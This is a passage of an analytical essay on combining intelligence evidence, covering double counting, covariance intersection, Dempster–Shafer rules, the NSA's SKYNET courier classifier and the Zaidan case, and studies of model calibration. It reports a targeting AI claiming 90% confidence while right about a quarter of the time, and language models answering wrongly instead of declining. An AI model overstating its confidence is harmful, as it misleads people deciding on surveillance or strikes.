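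Tracking software can lose the link between evidence and object without anyone noticing. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, describes a case where analysts attach evidence to an adversary's track, which then crosses a civilian's. If one vehicle was 98% likely to be hostile and the other 2%, and the tracker cannot tell which is which after they cross, the right figure for each is 50%. An officer who does not know about the crossing still sees 98% beside one of them, which Farrell warns could lead to a catastrophic error. His system marks both identities as entangled until new evidence distinguishes them.

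He also describes track stitching, in which software joins a new track to one that it dropped earlier. The new track inherits the old one's history, including any pattern-of-life assessment. This is useful if the join is right, but a wrong join attributes one driver's four days of visits to another driver, even though each visit was recorded accurately.

### One report, counted three times

An informant's tip can multiply the odds that a suspect is guilty by 10. If the probability of guilt was 1%, the tip raises it to about 9%. Suppose one agency files the tip, a second summarises it in its own database, and an allied service sends back a report based on that summary. Anyone who searches all three organisations' records finds three matching entries. An analyst who multiplies the odds by 10 for each entry gets 91%, but all three entries repeat the same tip, so the probability is still about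 9%.

Engineers call this data incest. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) illustrates it with online reviews. One reviewer's poor rating sways a second reviewer, and the first then takes the second's poor rating as fresh confirmation. The air controller in Uruzgan was in a similar position when the Predator pilot repeated the controller's own talk of tactical manoeuvring back to him.

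An analyst who has the original tip and knows every route it took can subtract the extra copies. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) works through a small network in which an algorithm removes the double counting completely. In the same network without the direct line from the original source to the final recipient, exact removal is impossible, because the recipient cannot subtract information it never received separately. Secrecy rules tend to remove this line, since an agency that protects its informants will pass on its conclusion and withhold the tip behind it.

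The best-documented case in intelligence concerns weapons rather than people. In 2002, US agencies concluded that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), a chapter by the presidential commission that investigated the mistake, found that virtually all the information had come from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also concluded that a "daily drumbeat" of reports on one topic in the president's daily briefing gave an impression of confirmation even when the reports all had the same source.

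Withdrawing a bad report is harder than spreading it. According to the commission, officials had discredited a different informant almost a year before Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, but the informant's material still reached the speech because the intelligence agencies had no uniform requirement to recall a fabricator's reports. If three databases hold copies of a tip, someone has to retract it in each one.

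Copies are hard to recognise when each has its own errors. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses test problems in which each report repeats a shared source with some random changes. Because the amount of copying is known, the paper can calculate the correct probability at every level of dependence and compare a language model's answer with it. In a target file, the amount of copying may be unknown, and two reports that differ in a date or a spelling may look like two witnesses.

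### Combining estimates when the overlap is unknown

Engineers who track vehicles with several sensors have worked for decades on how to combine sources whose errors may be related. Suppose two sources each locate a phone with a typical error of 100 metres. Averaging the two positions cuts the typical error to 71 metres if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 100 metres if the second source is a copy of the first. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses two such estimates to show why software that assumes independence becomes overconfident.

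Covariance intersection is a cautious method for cases where nobody knows the overlap. An estimate's variance is its average squared error, and one divided by the variance measures how much information the estimate holds. For independent sources one adds up the information. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of it:

1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

Here A and B are the two variances, P is the variance of the combined estimate, and ω (omega) is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the weights add up to one, combining an estimate with a copy of itself leaves the variance unchanged. For the two phone locations the method gives an error of 100 metres, which is correct if the second is a copy of the first and too large if it is not.

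*Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is the best possible guarantee for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation, but that it is often too conservative in practice. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that this is because the method treats all its sources as totally correlated and cannot use independent information they may contain.

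Split covariance intersection recovers some of the lost precision by separating each source's error into a part known to be independent and a part that may be shared. If half of each variance in the phone example is independent, the estimated error is 87 metres. Cros and colleagues extend this to errors whose correlation is known, such as a disturbance that affects every sensor alike.

All these versions assume that each source is unbiased and that its reported error is accurate. A source that is following the wrong car is biased, and no choice of weights can fix that.

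The counterpart for classification is to average the sources' evidence on a logarithmic scale instead of adding it up. For the six signals, this gives a probability of 0.5% whatever the true correlation. An analyst who used this method would no longer mistake someone with a driving job for a courier, but would also dismiss a real courier whom six independent sources together had given a 94% probability. With a suspected car bomber on the road, the second error could be worse.

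The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that sensors share the new information in each measurement where possible, rather than their full conclusions. An image analyst following this rule would pass on "two people under about four feet tall" and leave it to others to combine this with the tip. The book also recommends checking continually whether errors are as small as the system predicts, since a persistent mismatch suggests that the designers overlooked a correlation. A tracker can do this because it predicts where a car will be and measures the car's position a second later. Strike analysts rarely get such feedback.

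Military engineers know that sources can be dependent. The 2009 edition of NATO's standard for combining identification data, *STANAG 4162*, has a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies". But in Uruzgan, people combined the information over the radio and in their heads, where no such standard applied.

### Dempster–Shafer and the two doctors

Dempster–Shafer theory allows some of the belief based on a source to remain uncommitted. From camera footage, an analyst might assign 60% to "combatant" and 40% to "either combatant or civilian". The 40% is not the probability that the man is a civilian. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their beliefs, discarding contradictory combinations and scaling up the rest to add to 100%.

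The logician Lotfi Zadeh objected to that last step. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a paper from the 1980s, he notes that Dempster's rule requires independent sources and that its rescaling is open to question. His best-known example is a patient with a headache who sees two doctors. In Farrell's version, one doctor puts migraine at 99% and stroke at 1%, and the other puts allergies at 99% and stroke at 1%. Each doctor has ruled out the diagnosis the other thinks most likely, so stroke is the only one both allow, and Dempster's rule gives it a probability of 100%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same numbers.

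The example depends heavily on the zeros. If each doctor had given the other's diagnosis even a 0.1% chance, the combined probability of a stroke would be about 5%, with migraine and allergies at nearly 48% each. Defenders of the rule similarly argue that sources that are less than fully reliable should be discounted before they are combined. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* replies that discounting helps but does not fix the rule, since both doctors may be equally reliable and the user has no theory for knowing in advance when to trust the result. This objection has some force, but the calculation suggests that much of the trouble comes from experts who claim to have ruled out something they have not.

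Other rules handle the contradiction differently. Yager's rule assigns the contradictory belief to "one of these, but unknown which". *DSmT*, a paper proposing a rival theory, applies Yager's rule to a milder version of the example, which leaves only 1% on the unlikely diagnosis. Farrell prefers the transferable belief model for combat identification because a list of possible identities may be incomplete. That model assigns the contradictory belief to "none of these", which in his two-doctor example gives 0.01% to stroke and 99.99% to an unlisted illness.

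The model's safeguard can be lost when the user converts the beliefs into ordinary probabilities to make a decision, because the formula divides by the belief left after removing "none of these". For the two doctors, this brings stroke back to 100%. The warning then works only if the screen also displays the 99.99% assigned to "none of these" and the officer understands it.

Contradiction can also have causes other than a missing hypothesis. One source may be wrong, or the two may describe different people, for example because analysts attached one report to the wrong phone. Rescaling hides the contradiction in all of these cases, so a fusion system that uses it should at least report how much conflict it discarded. Analysts also shouldn't read Dempster–Shafer results as probabilities. In *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, Brodzik and Enders (2011) construct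 an example with some conflict between the sources in which the rule and the ordinary laws of probability give different answers.

### When fusion works

Fusing two sensors with independent errors gives a more accurate estimate than using one, and the gain can be larger when the sensors have different strengths, as when a radar measures a vehicle's distance and a camera measures its direction. For classification, the most useful new source is one that helps distinguish between the explanations that are still plausible.

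In the example of 200 drivers and one courier, a seventh signal that comes with the driving job adds nothing. Suppose instead that somebody compares the man's trips with his employer's delivery records, which match for 95% of drivers and 10% of couriers. A match, the more likely result, would clear him by cutting the probability that he is a courier from 0.5% to about 1 in 1,900, while a mismatch would raise it to about 8%. This one check changes the probability more than the last five signals together.

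Fusion also needs accurate estimates of each signal's reliability, because small exaggerations compound. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and analysts believe that each of six independent signals multiplies them by 5. They will report a probability of 94%, but the right answer is 42% if the true multiplier is 3, and 6% if it is 2. Machine scores need the same scrutiny, since neural networks are often overconfident even before their scores are combined with other evidence. The starting odds must also be right, which matters most when software searches a whole population, as the NSA's courier classifier did.

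### The missing aid worker

Bayes' rule distributes probability among the listed hypotheses. An unlisted hypothesis has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero.

Suppose a system recognises only two kinds of person, couriers and farmers. On any day a courier has a 40% chance of visiting several houses with a loaded car, and a farmer has a 10% chance. Each day with such visits multiplies the odds of "courier" by 4, and each day without them multiplies the odds by two-thirds. A drone is watching an aid worker, who makes such visits on half of all days. The system starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that he is a courier and raises it to 49% after 14 days, 95% after 20 and 99.96% after 30. The video is accurate and the days are independent, so correcting for sensor error or for correlation between days would not help.

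If someone adds "aid worker" to the list and assumes that aid workers are ten times as common as couriers, the probability of a courier given the same 30 days of video is about 5%.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, prove that this is a general problem. In their simplest example, a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses considered are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Both are equally wrong, so each should ideally get a probability of 50%. Instead, one of the two, determined by chance, gets a probability above 99% in about 73% of cases after 1,000 tosses, and in more than 99% of cases after a million.

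When both hypotheses are wrong but one is closer to the truth, more data eventually favours the closer one, but before then it can strongly favour the other. If a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times and the choice is between 42% and 60% heads, the worse hypothesis of 60% gets more than 99% support in 14.8% of runs. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method can become overconfident before it becomes reliable. They were trying to explain why analyses of evolutionary family trees return probabilities of 100% so often that researchers commonly print only the lower ones. In the aid worker's case, more data would eventually favour the wrong label of courier, because his errands resemble a courier's more than a farmer's.

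A rule that allows for "none of these" helps only if the evidence looks inconsistent. If six analysts all interpreted the errands as a courier's rounds, there would be no contradiction for Farrell's method to detect. Another safeguard is to check how well the winning hypothesis fits the data in absolute terms, not just whether it fits better than its rivals. A courier should make such visits on about 12 of 30 days, give or take 3, so the aid worker, who made them on 15, would pass. Over 300 days the expected number is 120, give or take 8 or 9, and his 150 would stand out. But that would take ten months of watching one man, and the mismatch would show only that the list of hypotheses was incomplete, so somebody would still have to find out that he worked for an aid group.

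## The NSA's courier classifier

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built software to pick out couriers from phone records. Al-Qaeda's leaders sent messages by courier, so following a courier could lead to them. The CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan partly by tracking a courier through calling patterns, according to The Intercept (2015). The Intercept published that article with slides leaked by Edward Snowden, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), in which a team reported how well its classifier had performed. Very few tests of a pattern-of-life classifier have become public.

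The team had "a handful" of selectors belonging to known couriers and wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. It searched about 55 million selectors, covering every phone in its Pakistani data that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. It did not use call chaining, which works outwards from a suspect's phone through his contacts. This made sense for data fusion, because a score that does not depend on a courier's contact list is less likely to repeat errors in it.

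### Eighty features of a phone

The NSA obtained call records in bulk from Pakistani phone companies. The records show which tower handled a phone and when, so a few weeks of them give a rough track of the owner's movements. The team calculated 80 features for each phone from these data. For example, it counted the towers each phone had used, and found that couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani phone users.

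A second set of slides, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists behaviour that analysts thought worth noticing, including receiving calls but not making them, swapping SIM cards or handsets often, switching the phone off frequently, and staying away overnight. Analysts could also ask who had gone from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. All of this has innocent explanations. A phone that only receives calls may belong to someone short of credit, and lorry drivers travel back and forth between the two cities.

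The team's first classifier averaged the known couriers' features into a profile, called a centroid, and scored every other phone by its distance from that profile. It did badly. At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of other phones with all the features and 43% with only "outgoing" ones, compared with 50% for guessing. An average also fits poorly if there is more than one kind of courier. One slide labels some of the al-Qaeda phones "remote" and others "local", and a profile halfway between the two might resemble neither.

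The second classifier was a random forest. A decision tree sorts phones with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 30 towers in a month and, if so, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. A random forest builds many trees, each from a random selection of phones and features, and scores a phone by the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. Unlike a centroid, a random forest can detect a combination, such as frequent travel with very few calls, even when neither is unusual by itself.

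With so few couriers to learn from, a forest can easily pick up coincidences. Six people chosen at random will all fall on the same side of the median for a given feature about one time in 32, so across 80 features we would expect them to match on two or three by chance. A tree can't distinguish these matches from real courier habits, so the team had to test the model on couriers left out of its training data.

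### The test

The team had seven known pairs, each consisting of a phone number and the identity of the SIM card. For each pair in turn, it trained the forest to distinguish the other six from 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, then scored the pair it had left out. It assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people.

The team then added more examples to the training data. It searched the agency's reports for the word "courier", took the phone numbers in them, discarded any that were not mobiles and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The NSA slides give these results:

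| Method | False positive rate with half of couriers missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Phones already under surveillance in top 500 | In top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | n/a | n/a |
| Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | n/a | n/a |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

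The first two measures come from the test on 100,000 phones, and the last two from scanning all 55 million.

A false positive rate of 0.18% among 100,000 phones means that about 180 random phones scored higher than the middle one of the seven couriers. With the extra training data, only about eight did. Each rate therefore depends heavily on the score of a single courier's phone. The 50% miss rate is just as unreliable. If the threshold caught four of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would catch runs from 18% to 90%.

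The team calculated the mean reciprocal rank by dividing 1 by each courier's place in the ranking and averaging the results, so a model that always put the courier first would score 1. The average over the seven couriers was 1/9.9. A single first place would have brought it to at least 1/7, so in every case the model ranked at least one random phone above the real courier's.

Adding the phones from reports improved the false positive rate but made this measure worse, because the median courier moved up the ranking while the couriers at the top moved down. The team's closing slide gives the better figure for each measure, 0.008% for the false positive rate and "~1/10" for the other, although the two figures come from different versions of the model.

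### From a low error rate to a long list

Applied to 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.18% flags 99,000 innocent people, counting one person per phone. At 0.008% it flags 4,400. The positive predictive value depends on how many couriers there are. Nobody has published an estimate, but the calculation is easy for any assumed number, if the model catches half of them:

| Real couriers in Pakistan | Couriers caught | Positive predictive value at 0.18% | Positive predictive value at 0.008% |
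|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 | 4.3% | 50% |

Even at the lower rate, half of the flagged people would be couriers only if about 8,800 couriers existed. The team was looking for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leadership, a few men in hiding who seem unlikely to have needed thousands.

This estimate slightly overstates the classifier's error rate because it assumes that all the random phones belonged to innocent people. If some of the eight random phones that outscored the middle courier belonged to couriers, the test wrongly counted them as errors. In the case most favourable to the NSA, the 4,400 would be the total number of people flagged, including couriers. Half of them would then be correctly flagged if 4,400 couriers existed, which is an implausibly large number.

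But the NSA did not have to use the threshold in the table. Its analysts looked at the 500 highest scores, a much stricter cut that would let through about one phone in 110,000. A test on 100,000 random phones is too small to measure the error rate at that cut, and seven couriers are too few to estimate how many real couriers to expect among the 500.

### Labels from earlier suspicion

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism of the test. He told Ars Technica that if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records, its assessment was "completely bullshit". Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeats the concern that the team did not test on new data. The concern seems wrong for the seven couriers, since the team held each one out in turn, as Popular Science's *Can The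 NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* correctly describes.

The criticism may still apply to the innocent phones. The slides mention 100,000 random phones for training and 100,000 for testing, but do not make clear whether these were different phones. A random forest tends to give low scores to phones that were labeled innocent in its training data, so if the team reused the same phones, the real false positive rate could be much higher than 0.18%. Ball was more measured when he spoke to SC Magazine, calling random forests a good algorithm but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

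Holding out phones cannot fix a sample that is, in his word, "unrepresentative." The NSA knew about these seven because somebody had already identified them, perhaps through their phones. More careful couriers would not be in the sample. The seven pairs may also represent fewer than seven people, because couriers swap SIM cards. If one man used two of the pairs, the NSA would have trained the model on one of his phones and tested it on the other.

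The phones from reports are even weaker evidence. A number in a report that contains the word "courier" could belong to a courier, his brother, or someone the analysts had investigated and cleared. The team then kept only the numbers with interesting travel patterns, although travel was one of the things the model was supposed to assess. To some extent, the classifier was learning which phones had already interested NSA analysts (see the section on machine learning experiments). Reports about the seven couriers may also have mentioned their other phones, which would have made the held-out pairs easier to find.

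The team's test on the full population had a similar weakness. They counted how many of the top 500 phones were already "tasked", meaning under NSA surveillance. The count was 21, which one slide's title describes as "leading us to believe that we're on the right track". Chance would have produced 0.64, so the model had clearly learned something. But 0.64 in 500 implies that the NSA was already monitoring about 70,000 of the 55 million phones, if the calculation covered the same population, and most of those phones' users can't have been couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The people counted as successes included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist", according to The Intercept's account of the visible part of the list of top results.

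The increase from 5 to 21 tasked phones came after the team added the numbers from reports. Analysts had probably already put some of those numbers under surveillance. If the team left them in the 55 million it scanned, the forest would have ranked them highly because it had trained on them. Nobody outside the agency knows whether the team removed them.

The other 479 phones in the top 500 were not under surveillance, or "untasked". The team presented "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" as discoveries. It thus treated a tasked phone near the top as confirmation that the model worked and an untasked one as a new lead. A low total of tasked phones would have counted against the model, but no single phone could. The team acknowledged that much work remained and that the number of tasked phones was only "hopefully indicative" of good performance in use.

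### Ahmad Zaidan

The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide shows his photograph and a number from a US terrorism watch list, and lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera".

Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son and received tapes from al-Qaeda for broadcast. He "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. Letters from bin Laden's house support his account. They show bin Laden discussing a documentary Zaidan wanted to make and worrying that the US might be following him to meetings. Peter Bergen, a journalist who also interviewed bin Laden, told The Intercept that by the same standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

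The model may have measured Zaidan's behaviour accurately. He travelled between the cities that couriers used, and his work required him to talk to militants. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he describes journalists as "some sort of go-between". But the forest had only two categories, known couriers and random Pakistanis, like the system that could classify an aid worker only as a courier or a farmer. If 100 reporters in Pakistan covered militant groups, the chance that the 100,000 random phones included at least one of theirs was about one in six. The forest was probably not trained on any journalist like Zaidan, so it had no basis for separating his trips from a courier's.

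His case also shows how a score can look like independent confirmation. Zaidan already had a watch list number, so somebody had suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015) describes the program as re-identifying him. An analyst reading his file would find a watch list entry and a high score from a classifier that had not used the watch list, but both could have resulted from the same reporting trips. The NSA declined to explain the basis for either.

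Syria's transitional president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, appointed Zaidan media adviser in August 2025, and Zaidan still held the post a year later (Eyon, 2026, *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch*). Jordan Daily calls him a former Muslim Brotherhood figure, so the slide's second label may have had some basis, despite his denial, but that would not make him a courier for al-Qaeda.

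### Did scores lead to killings?

In February 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in Ars Technica that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. They had some grounds for concern. Michael Hayden, a former NSA and CIA director, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". According to Statewatch's *USA*, The Intercept reported the same year that electronic surveillance was the main method of locating drone targets. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that drones had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, and that the US classed most of them as extremists, though they may have been innocent.

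The slides do not support the figure of thousands. The 99,000 people are those the model would flag at one threshold, and nothing suggests that anyone compiled a list of them, let alone attacked them. The dates do not fit well either. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 430 US drone strikes in Pakistan, and 344 of them had happened by about late summer 2012, a few months after the team presented its "preliminary" findings. At six to ten deaths per strike, the remaining 86 strikes killed roughly 520 to 860 people, including any real militants. Thousands of innocent people could have died because of SKYNET only if analysts had relied on its scores for years before that presentation.

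Martin Robbins replied to Ars Technica in the Guardian. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, summarises Robbins's case as three points: sifting a large dataset for candidates is normal practice, the candidates were leads for tracking an organisation and not likely targets, and the slides described an experiment that was not yet in operation. The second set of slides fits this reading fairly well, since it lists the courier models as one of many inputs and shows a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the results. A courier is also more useful alive to anyone who hopes to follow him to his superiors.

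The slides do not show what happened to a phone after analysts put it under surveillance. In 2018 a US federal judge dismissed Zaidan's attempt to be removed from any list of people the government might kill. The judge found no plausible link between the SKYNET results and such a list, and noted that Zaidan had not named anyone in the results whom a drone had attacked. The ruling concerned what Zaidan could allege, and the evidence that might settle the question is secret. Zaidan survived even though the program had scored him highly and the government had labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. This counts against the idea that a high score led directly to a strike, but he was a well-known journalist living openly in a capital city, where a drone strike would have been much harder to justify than in the tribal areas.

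Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* takes the most plausible position, that the US probably did not select targets by score alone but may have used such analysis as one source among several. That use is also risky. If there were 100 couriers, a man flagged by the better version of the model would have about a 1% chance of being one. This may be enough to decide whose phone to examine next, though it would mean surveilling thousands of innocent people. An analyst who then watched the man and noted long drives, overnight trips and few calls should not count these as new evidence, because much of the score came from the same behavior.

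Officials counted unidentified men killed in strikes as combatants by default, so the NSA was unlikely to learn from a strike that a flagged man had been innocent, as emptywheel points out.

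## Machine learning experiments on inherited and added error

An inherited error is already in a model's training labels or data, for example because somebody misjudged similar people earlier. An added error comes from the model or from the scale of its use. SKYNET risked both, since the NSA took some of its training labels from old reports and then ran the model on 55 million phones. The leaked slides do not show how much of each kind of error occurred. Researchers can separate the two in experiments because they know the right answers and can alter the labels or inputs. Most of these experiments use civilian data, such as hospital records, satellite pictures and quiz questions.

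### Learning whom analysts suspected

Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. If analysts supplied the labels, the model learns to predict what analysts would have written.

Random mistakes in the labels usually do less harm than mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose a clerk enters 20% of labels the wrong way round at random. Men who behave like couriers will still be labeled "courier" 80% of the time, and other men 20% of the time, so with enough examples a model can find the right dividing line. But suppose analysts have marked 100 men as couriers, and 70 of them are long-distance drivers. A model trained on these labels will learn to mark drivers as couriers too, and more examples labeled the same way will only make it copy the mistake more exactly.

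The usual test, which checks the model against labelled cases held back from training, does not reveal this because the same analysts labelled those cases. A model that reproduced their decisions perfectly would score 100% even if only 30% of the men it marked were couriers. Its confidence scores could also look accurate. Of 100 men with a score of 95%, analysts might have marked 95, of whom about 29 would be couriers.

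A proxy label stands in for something that nobody recorded. An arrest is a proxy for a crime, and a past hiring decision is a proxy for being good at the job. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes how hiring tools trained on past decisions, at Amazon and elsewhere, reinforced the old biases. In pattern-of-life analysis, "named in a report" and "enemy killed in action" are proxies for being a fighter.

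Training on many analysts' judgements averages out mistakes that differ from one analyst to the next, so a model might do better than the typical analyst on a night shift. But it doesn't correct a mistaken belief that the analysts share. How much harm this would do in a targeting system depends on how often the analysts were wrong, and the casualty records are too poor to show how often that was.

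### When a system's output becomes its data

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, and police commanders send patrols there. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records list 11 arrests in the north and 10 in the south. The software forecasts more crime in the north, so commanders send their only patrol there, and it can make arrests only in that district. If it makes one a day, after 100 days the records contain 111 arrests in the north and 10 in the south, which seems to confirm the forecast.

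Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved in a mathematical model why predictive policing software keeps sending police back to the same places whatever the true crime rate. Crimes reported by the public do not depend on where police patrolled, so they weaken this feedback loop, but they do not remove it. The researchers could remove it by adjusting the system's input, in effect accounting for how often the system had sent police to each place. The Oxford Handbook chapter cites research on PredPol, a widely used program that identified mainly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. Arrests there then became new training data.

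Like a police patrol, a drone crew can find suspicious behaviour only where it looks. Drone records are worse than police records in one way, because a court may acquit a man whom the police arrested, but US officials counted unidentified men killed in strikes as enemies by default. A model trained on those records would learn to treat the strikes as correct. Reports from relatives and journalists could serve the same purpose as crimes reported by the public. If the policing result carries over, they would reduce the error without eliminating it. Militaries disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how often this feedback loop occurs in practice.

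### Confidence on unfamiliar images

A neural network can be overconfident even when its training labels are perfect. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks were more accurate than the smaller ones of earlier decades but worse calibrated. Training pushes a network to assign more probability to the right answer, and this can continue after the network gets nearly every training example right. Its confidence scores then drift towards 100% while its accuracy on new examples hardly changes.

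The gap between confidence and accuracy can become much larger when the input changes. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had worked well on data that showed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90% confidence.

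A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in favour, while a 25% success rate means odds of 1 to 3. Anyone who combined the 90% score with other evidence would have overstated the odds by a factor of 27. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, but he described the data as too narrow, not as wrong. The narrow data explain why the program failed on the new view, but the model added the 90% confidence rather than inheriting it from the data.

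Simpson's account is a general's anecdote, not a published experiment. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the trial can't show which change mattered, and he did not give the number of images. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", a stronger claim than Simpson made.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled civilian study, tested 16 image models on four collections of satellite and aerial pictures. On clear pictures the models classified the scene correctly 84% of the time on average, and most were well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of less than four percentage points. The study then added simulated cloud at five levels. Accuracy fell to 34% at the middle level and 15% at the highest, where cloud covered the whole picture. At that highest level,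 the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy ranged from 32 to 82 points.

Simulated sensor noise reduced accuracy more than cloud did, to 15% at the middle level, while motion blur like that from a moving camera left it at 66%. Almost every model became overconfident, and good calibration on clear pictures did almost nothing to predict which models would be well calibrated under cloud. An army that chose a model by testing it in good weather would therefore have learned little about how it behaves in bad weather.

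Models trained on satellite and aerial pictures did worse on this measure than models trained on ordinary photographs. At the middle level of cloud, the gap was about 40 points for the specialists and 24 for the generalists. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the specialists' internal representation of a picture changes less as the picture deteriorates, which would keep their confidence from falling. They found this pattern across models but did not run an intervention to test whether it was causal, and one specialist with an equally rigid representation was the least overconfident of all.

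Accuracy may have collapsed partly because the artificial damage was so harsh. Lehmann and colleagues cite a benchmark of real changes in place, sensor and date, in which performance fell by only 15 to 20%. None of their pictures required a model to judge what a person was doing, which is a harder task with less agreement about the right answer. They also surveyed 152 papers introducing models for satellite and aerial data and found that none reported a measure of calibration, which may be the most worrying detail for anyone buying such models.

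### Adding a second kind of input

Fusion usually makes a model more accurate, and the tests do not support a general claim that it only adds confidence. They do show that accuracy and calibration do not always improve together.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, used the records and chest X-rays of intensive-care patients to predict 25 medical conditions. Their measure of accuracy was the chance that a model ranks a patient who has a condition above one who does not:

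| Model | Chance of ranking the right patient higher | Average gap between confidence and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Records alone | 68.1% | 1.42 points |
| X-rays alone | 65.4% | 9.41 points |
| Both, best of three designs | 73.9% | 2.08 points |

The fused model was better at telling patients apart than a model using either input alone, but its probabilities were less trustworthy than those from the records alone. The other two fusion designs had gaps of 2.32 and 2.54 points. A gap of two points is small, and the fused model was far better calibrated than the X-ray model. The researchers also report very large errors among patients who had each condition, but even a well-calibrated model would show these, because a 10% risk can be right for a group and still look much too low for the one member in ten who falls ill. The result comes from one collection of hospital data and does not establish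 what caused the extra error.

One input can also dominate. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models that handle both text and images a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked the models either what the caption said or what the picture showed. Models often reported the same input regardless of the question, though which input varied by model. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) paired an image of one arithmetic problem with text setting out a different one. Reliance on image or text varied with the task, the evidence and the model, and the pattern recurred in the newer GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

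A strike cell using a vision-language model would want to know whether a written tip can outweigh the video. Earlier work had described these models as having "blind faith in text". *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) attributes most of this apparent faith to the text being stronger evidence in those tests, and some to bias. When the text was garbled or the image blurred step by step, models shifted towards whichever input was still legible. This is fairly reassuring about poor video but less so about false tips, because a false tip can be perfectly legible and blurred footage would push such a model towards believing it.

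A model's confidence does not always fall when an input stops being informative. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added increasing amounts of noise to the part of a picture that held the answer. Accuracy fell sharply, but the probabilities the model assigned to its own words barely changed. Calibration can also suffer when an input is missing altogether. According to *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), a language model adapted to handle images can be much worse calibrated on text alone than the original text-only version. A system tuned on video and phone records together might therefore be least reliable on nights without drone video.

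### Language models and long files

Language models can read an entire target file, so researchers could repeat Oskamp's experiment on them and measure how their confidence changes as they receive more pages. The closest tests measure slightly different things.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares how models answer questions with and without documents to consult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them. Documents improved overall performance, but when they did not contain enough information to settle a question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The researchers suspect that having any material to consult makes a model more confident, though they measured how often models answered, not how confident they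 were.

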